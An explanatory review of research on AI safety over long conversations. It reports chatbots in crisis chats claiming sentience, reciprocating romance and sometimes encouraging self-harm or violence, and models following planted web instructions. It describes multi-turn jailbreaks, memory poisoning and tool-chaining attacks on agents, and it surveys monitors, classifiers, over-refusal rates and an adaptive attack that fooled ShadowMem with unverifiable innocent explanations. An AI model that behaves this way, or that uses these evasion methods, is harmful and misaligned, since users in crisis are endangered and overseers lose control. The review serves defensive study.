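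OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses requests that look harmless until the model considers what the user said earlier. After further training, safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI also began writing short, temporary notes about serious warning signs for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. With these changes, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

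The post gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50 percent could mean that safe responses rose from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent. The tests do show that the model had been missing information from earlier in the conversation, since training it to use that information raised the number of safe responses.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models against a simulated user who persistently pursued one harmful goal. Models from several developers gave safe responses less often as the conversation went on, while a larger share of the user's messages counted as safe towards the end. A filter that judged only the user's latest message would therefore have tended to flag fewer messages as the model's replies became less safe.

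The study does not attribute the decline to length alone. With each turn, a persistent attacker also applies more pressure and makes another attempt, and the model's previous answers accumulate. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to fill some conversations with unrelated material and then make the same harmful request at different points. OpenAI's evidence from ordinary use has the same problem, because people who talk to a chatbot for hours about a crisis differ from people who ask it one question.

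### Transcripts from people who reported harm

Researchers outside the companies seldom see real conversations of that length. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained them from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, partly through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a small number of very long conversations contain much of the text. Most of the messages come from conversations with GPT-4o.

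A language model labelled each message using 28 categories. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. A message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long as after other messages. A chatbot's claim to be sentient also predicted a longer conversation.

Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns. The correlation could also arise because romantic messages keep people talking, or because people who are already attached to a chatbot both write such messages and stay longer. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do so within the next three messages. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's persona depends heavily on the user's latest message.

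The most serious failures involved users in crisis. The researchers identified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and it encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 percent, or about seven. The chatbot encouraged the user in a third of the 82 cases involving violence towards others, according to the paper's summary and chart. One passage in the text gives 17 percent, which appears to be the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

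These percentages can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user, because the participants came forward after being harmed and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study can show how conversations go wrong, but not how often. OpenAI's figures cover all of its users, but outsiders can't read the conversations behind them.

In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human readers 77.9 percent of the time. The researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and accepted 69 of the 81 suicidal flags and 82 of the 133 violent flags. They did not read all the unflagged messages, so the logs may contain crises that both they and the model missed.

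### Planted instructions on the open web

Researchers can search for indirect prompt injections instead of waiting for victims. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 known phrases. They then reviewed the matches, because many pages that contain such phrases are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts.

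That is about 8 pages and 11 hosts per million. An agent that read 1,000 random pages would have about a 0.8 percent chance of meeting at least one injection. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and injections were rarer on the most popular sites and more common in some categories, including job listings and shopping. An agent that helps people apply for jobs would therefore meet them more often than one that reads major news sites.

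Most of the planted texts had little in common with the attacks in contests. The researchers added more than 3,000 injections from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 by purpose, allowing a text to have more than one. The largest group, with 8,894 texts, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. The texts also included 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, and only 13 meant to extract secrets. Site operators had written about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, whereas the attacker in most laboratory tests is an outsider who plants text in somebody else's page or inbox.

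Khodayari and Acharya then gave 100 of the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. When the pages were in plain text, the models followed the injection 3.9 percent of the time on average, and the small models 8.0 percent. The rate was 1.1 percent when the models received the page's HTML, which contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers. Closed commercial models complied in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

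Some of the low rates reflect errors rather than resistance to the attacks. About 20 percent of the trials with HTML code failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The models also had no tools and only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would take a harmful action. Still, these rates are a better guide to how an ordinary web page affects a model than the results of a contest in which skilled people attack the same agent for weeks.

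Google searched Common Crawl itself and also found that false positives vastly outnumbered real attacks. As quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the genuine injections were mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, and seldom used advanced methods from research. But malicious ones increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected that organised tools were involved.

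Khodayari and Acharya point out that Google's report gives no estimate of prevalence. A rise of 32 percent could mean 32 additional pages or 32,000. Their own figures are a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses new wording, other languages and text that a site shows only to AI agents. The figures also describe the web as it was in October 2025, and attackers have more reason to write injections now that many more people use agents that can send email and spend money.

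Web scans also miss private material. Common Crawl doesn't collect emails, calendar invitations or the order records that a refund agent reads, which is where an attacker targeting a particular victim would put the injected text. The seller's packing note could redirect refunds for months without raising the measured rate.

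## Whether defences for single messages protect conversations

Many defences inspect one message, reply or document at a time. To find out whether such a defence also protects a conversation, a researcher would run it against a short and a long version of the same attack, and on harmless conversations to count false alarms. Most published tests do only part of this.

### Simple defences against STING

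Talokar and colleagues tested three lightweight defences on Qwen3-Next while STING, their simulated malicious user, attacked it with up to five strategies per task. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, scanned each user message and stopped the agent if it detected a jailbreak or an injection. OpenAI's moderation filter checked both the user's messages and the agent's replies. The third defence was a safety instruction in the system prompt. The table shows the relative changes in English.

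| Defence | Harm score under STING | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | −3.8% | −1.5% |
| Moderation filter | −12.5% | 0.0% |
| Safety instruction | −38.9% | −5.7% |

Without a defence, STING's harm score was about 68 percent. The classifier lowered it only to about 65 percent. The safety instruction lowered it to about 41 percent, still higher than the 35.1 percent that a single plain request achieved with no defence. Results were similar in six other languages, where the instruction cut the score by 33 to 41 percent and the classifier by at most 2.4 percent.

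The difference probably comes from the information each defence uses. STING writes its messages in a harmless-looking persona, so a jailbreak detector has little to detect in any one message. The moderation filter checks for harmful text, but much of the harm is in the tool calls. The safety instruction acts on the model, which reads the whole history before every reply.

The main results don't show how well the same defences work against plain harmful prompts, so we can't tell how much protection they lose in conversations. The harmless tasks were also single prompts. An instruction that lowers performance by 5.7 percent on those tasks could lower it by more or less in a long, harmless conversation.

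### AgentLAB's conclusion and its results

Jiang and colleagues conclude from *AgentLAB* that defences designed for one-shot attacks are difficult to adapt to long ones. They tested two defences against each type of attack. When the user was the attacker, they either added a safety reminder to the agent's context or screened the user's messages with the classifier Llama Guard. When the attacker planted text in the environment, they either repeated the user's request in the context or screened tool results with a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six agents.

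| Attack | No defence | Reminder or repeated request | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% |
| Objective drifting | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | 32% | 38% |

The detector worked well against long task injection, cutting its success rate from 93.1 to 6.9 percent on Qwen-3 and from 79.9 to 12.7 percent on GPT-4o. It did much less against memory poisoning on two of the models, where the success rate fell from 48.0 to 41.2 percent (Qwen-3) and from 38.8 to 32.7 percent (Claude 4.5). On GPT-4o it halved the rate, from 63.3 to 31.6 percent. The results therefore support the conclusion that no defence worked against every attack, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion.

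In task injection, the planted text has to direct the agent towards particular actions, and the detector reads it in the same tool result as the agent. Spreading the directions over several results doesn't help the attacker much if some of them still look like directions. But a poisoned memory may contain only a false statement about the user's preferences, and it takes effect later, when the agent retrieves it from its own memory. Torres and colleagues found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, which caught most planted orders but few planted facts.

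Llama Guard's results are harder to explain this way. Tool chaining uses harmless-looking requests, yet the filter reduced it far more than it reduced intent hijacking, possibly because tool chaining takes more messages and so gives the filter more chances to stop it. Those extra messages also create more chances for false alarms, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many harmless tasks the agents completed with the defences on.

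### The same defences against short and long injections

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, comes closer to testing transfer directly. It tests several defences against both AgentDojo's one-shot "important message" and PI2, an attack that adapts its planted texts to the context and uses 3.5 of them on average. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, and the table shows results averaged across the three models.

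| Defence | One-shot attack succeeds | Long attack succeeds | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 95% | 75% |
| Marking tool results as data | 71% | 93% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 43% | 80% | 80% |
| MELON | 33% | 46% | 69% |
| Injection detector | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| IPIGuard | 2% | 2% | 69% |

MELON assesses each action before the agent takes it, and IPIGuard passes tool results through another model to suppress injections.

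Repeating the user's request stopped 45 percent of the one-shot attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 15 percent of the long ones. The detector stopped about 80 percent of both, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 75 to 26 percent. The detector in *AgentLAB* is of the same general kind, so despite its good results, it may have similarly reduced the share of harmless tasks completed.

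How well the defences carried over to long attacks also depended on the model. MELON stopped every long attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 79 percent succeeded on Llama. The detector let through 36 percent of long attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 4 percent on Qwen3. The percentages are consistent with sets of 56 attacks and 37 harmless tasks per model, so small differences could be chance. PI2 is also worded differently from the one-shot attack, so length alone may not explain the gaps.

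### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

One remedy is to show the filter more of the conversation, as Anthropic did with one of its classifier defences between 2025 and 2026.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits school-level chemistry explanations but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate training examples, including multi-turn attacks. The researchers used these examples to train one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the model's output. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, and can stop the reply partway through.

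Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by prototype classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The model also refused many harmless requests. With a later version of the classifiers, which was not part of that test, the model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. The later version raised refusals in ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

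Attackers exploited a gap between the two classifiers by scattering a request through a long, harmless-looking input, or by getting the model to replace revealing words so that its reply looked harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

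This first exchange classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers switched to screening all traffic with a probe that reads the model's activations and takes little compute. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide. Because the probe can pass an exchange on instead of refusing it, it can be set to flag exchanges more readily. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1 percent.

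In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier rate of 0.38 percent, but their reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came before the new design.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that the new system is harder to break. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

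These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not protect the refund agent. Cunningham and colleagues also don't separate their results by number of turns. Reading the whole exchange should help the classifiers catch gradual attacks, but the published tests don't measure how much it helps.

### Stopping the reply that completes the harm

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still intervene too early or too late. Blocking the opening questions also stops students and professionals who ask the same things, but by the time the intent is obvious, the attacker may already have what they need.

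Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as

t* = min{t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1}

Here x_t is the conversation up to turn t, including the reply the model has written but not yet sent. Suff equals 1 if that text is enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g. The same user messages can have different values of t*, because a vague reply may not give the attacker enough information when a detailed one would.

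The researchers trained a monitor called TurnGate, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, to block the reply at t*. Their data consisted of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and computer security, with the harmless ones chosen to use similar technical terms. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on test conversations from new requests. An attack counts as missed if the monitor doesn't intervene by t*.

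| Monitor | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the whole exchange | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, reading the whole exchange | 70.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for whole conversations | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 16.6% |

A detector can read the whole conversation and still miss attacks. Llama Guard missed almost all of them, and GPT-5.2 missed more when it could read the replies than when it could not. Training on labels that mark the decisive turn made the biggest difference to the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

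TurnGate's 16.6 percent false alarm rate comes from harmless conversations that were deliberately difficult, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. But it does suggest that people who work in sensitive fields would often get unnecessary refusals. The monitor's performance also depended on the topics it was trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50.3 percent of attacks about computer security, compared with 20.8 percent when they trained it on computer security.

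TurnGate mostly delayed persistent attackers rather than stopping them. When an attacker could change course after a block, the success rate was 26 percent after one round of attempts and just under 68 percent after five. If each round had an independent 26 percent chance of success, the rate after five would be 78 percent.

Wei, Lee and Erichson later retrained TurnGate with different reward schemes. In the original scheme, the reward for a decision at one turn also depends on what happens in later turns. Rewarding each decision only for its own turn worked almost as well, once the researchers adjusted the threshold for blocking. This simplifies training, but the monitor still read the whole conversation in these tests, so they do not show that it could work with less history.

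### A separate memory for warning signs

An agent's history can become too long for a monitor to reread before every tool call. Wang and colleagues' own defence, ShadowMem, keeps a short running record of the facts that matter for security. Before each action, the system updates the record:

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

M maintains the record m, and s is the latest step, including the action, its result and any new user message. A judge then uses m_t, which the agent never reads, to approve or reject the next action. For the refund agent, the record might show that a customer missed the deadline, asked about exceptions and then claimed that a clerk had approved one.

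The researchers trained one small model to do both jobs. ShadowMem cut the success rate of STAC's chains of harmless-looking tool calls from 100 to 8.3 percent, while the agent completed 94.4 percent of harmless tasks. It processed about 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for a similarly trained judge that reread the whole history. That judge let through 16.7 percent of attacks and allowed 77.8 percent of harmless tasks. No attack using PI2's planted instructions succeeded against ShadowMem.

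The STAC percentages are consistent with 24 attacks and 18 harmless tasks. If those counts are right, 8.3 percent is two successful attacks, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 27 percent. ShadowMem was also trained on other examples of the attacks used to test it, an advantage the competing defences against PI2 did not have. Without training, ShadowMem rejected every STAC attack and every harmless task.

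The researchers then let attackers adapt to the defence. The attack success rate rose to 12.5 percent when the attacker knew how ShadowMem worked and targeted both of its parts. It reached 25.0 percent when a strong coding agent could also read the security record and the judge's reasons for each rejection. One successful attack gave an innocent explanation in advance for each suspicious fact the monitor would record. The explanations concerned events outside the conversation, so the monitor could not check them.

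### Safety training on conversations

Developers can also train the model itself on long attacks, which should help if its earlier safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges.

*Not All Turns Matter* describes two methods for training models to resist multi-turn attacks. The ActorAttack researchers train the model to refuse at the first turn where it would begin to produce harmful content, and mix in twice as many ordinary helpful conversations. MUSE-D trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, at risky intermediate turns as well as the final one. This can improve safety, but it often teaches the model to refuse at intermediate turns that are only potentially risky, which makes it less helpful.

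*TRACE* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by training Llama 3.1 8B to reason, before each reply, about whether a harmful or a harmless purpose better explains the conversation so far. The training data includes harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, so the same training step that teaches the model to recognise real attacks also penalises it for treating every sensitive subject as an attack.

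A system can also warn the model and leave the response to it. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), a small model reads the conversation and adds a warning to the user's latest message if it detects a risk. *SafeMT* (2026) tested 17 models that handle both images and text, and found that attacks became more successful as conversations grew longer. Its moderator checks for hidden intent and gives the model the relevant safety policy, which reduced attack success more than existing filters did. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2026), Hu and colleagues adjust the model at every turn, using a program that predicts whether the conversation is becoming unsafe. They report a better balance between safety and unnecessary refusals than safety training, prompts or small filters achieved. These studies use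 different models and attacks, so they don't establish which approach works best.

### False alarms over a whole conversation

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one message can matter in a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 percent in ten messages and about 9.5 percent in 100. An agent that works through hundreds of documents and tool results faces the same problem if a detector checks each one.

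Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 honest customers and ten dishonest ones a day, and each honest customer has a ten-message conversation. A filter with this error rate would interrupt about 100 honest customers. Even if it caught every dishonest customer, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

In practice, a filter's false alarms are not independent. A pharmacist who asks about dangerous doses may set off the filter repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. If false alarms cluster like this, fewer than 1 percent of ten-message conversations will contain one, but the same people will experience most of them. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on complete harmless conversations, including some about sensitive subjects.

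Averaging the risk of all messages would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide attacks, because nine harmless messages can outweigh one dangerous request. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a filter with several checkpoints, cites an analysis showing that such averages cannot work reliably. The harm done by an alarm also matters. Ending a conversation may drive away a customer, while sending it to a stronger classifier only uses a little computing time.

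### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

All these defences try to recognise an attack or make the model resist it. Developers can also assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent, and restrict what happens then.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, separates control from data. One model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted documents. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A sentence in a document can therefore change a value in the program, but it can't add a new step.

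For a valid refund, the program might look up the order, check the delivery date and pay the buyer. Text in the seller's packing note can't add a payment to the seller, because the model that writes the program never reads the note. But if the program takes the account number from the order record, the note could still supply a false number. The marketplace also needs a rule that the refund tool accepts account numbers only from the buyer's verified profile.

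*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why such checks can do more than ordinary permissions. An agent with permission to send email can still leak private data in an email that looks plausible. CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from, while allowing others. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and the paper points out that features of this language make it hard to prove in advance that data will never flow where it shouldn't.

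The approach suits tasks that the agent can plan before it reads any untrusted text. It is less suitable when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, because the plan then depends on the email. It also relies on someone writing correct rules for each tool.

A simpler measure is least privilege, giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The refund tool could pay only the account that made the purchase, refuse any order older than thirty days and refer large refunds to a clerk. Six turns of persuasion would then achieve no more than one, because the agent could not issue a refund outside these limits. The marketplace would lose some convenience, because the agent could no longer handle legitimate exceptions by itself.

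Identity checks also belong outside the model. If a customer claims to be a manager, the marketplace's login system can check the claim. *Cognitive Firewall* similarly distinguishes credentials attached to a session from roles that a user claims in the conversation. Meta's account-recovery system lacked such a check. If the software required proof of important claims, a check would also help against the attackers who got past ShadowMem with unverifiable explanations.

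These limits do little to prevent harmful text. Someone who persuades a chat model to explain how to make a weapon needs no tool or special permission. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a malicious user from asking for a harmful plan. A false statement in a document can still end up in a summary that a person believes. For these cases, developers still depend on the model's training and on filters, though both are imperfect.

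### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences and found that adaptive attackers defeated most of them. A defence's success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work once attackers know about it.

STING and *AgentLAB* use attackers who adapt to the agent's replies, which is a harder test than replaying old prompts. But in *AgentLAB*, the attacker sees only the agent's behaviour and sometimes its reasoning, not the design of the detector. An attacker who could test planted texts on the detector before using them might get more than 6.9 percent of task injections past it on Qwen-3.

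To test a filter for the refund agent, the marketplace could tell skilled attackers how the filter works and give them a fixed number of single messages and conversations. It would count the forbidden refunds as the number of tries grew, and also run the filter on complete conversations with honest customers. It should then repeat the test with strict limits on the refund tool instead of the filter. If hardly any forbidden refunds got through, the marketplace could let the agent talk to customers more freely.
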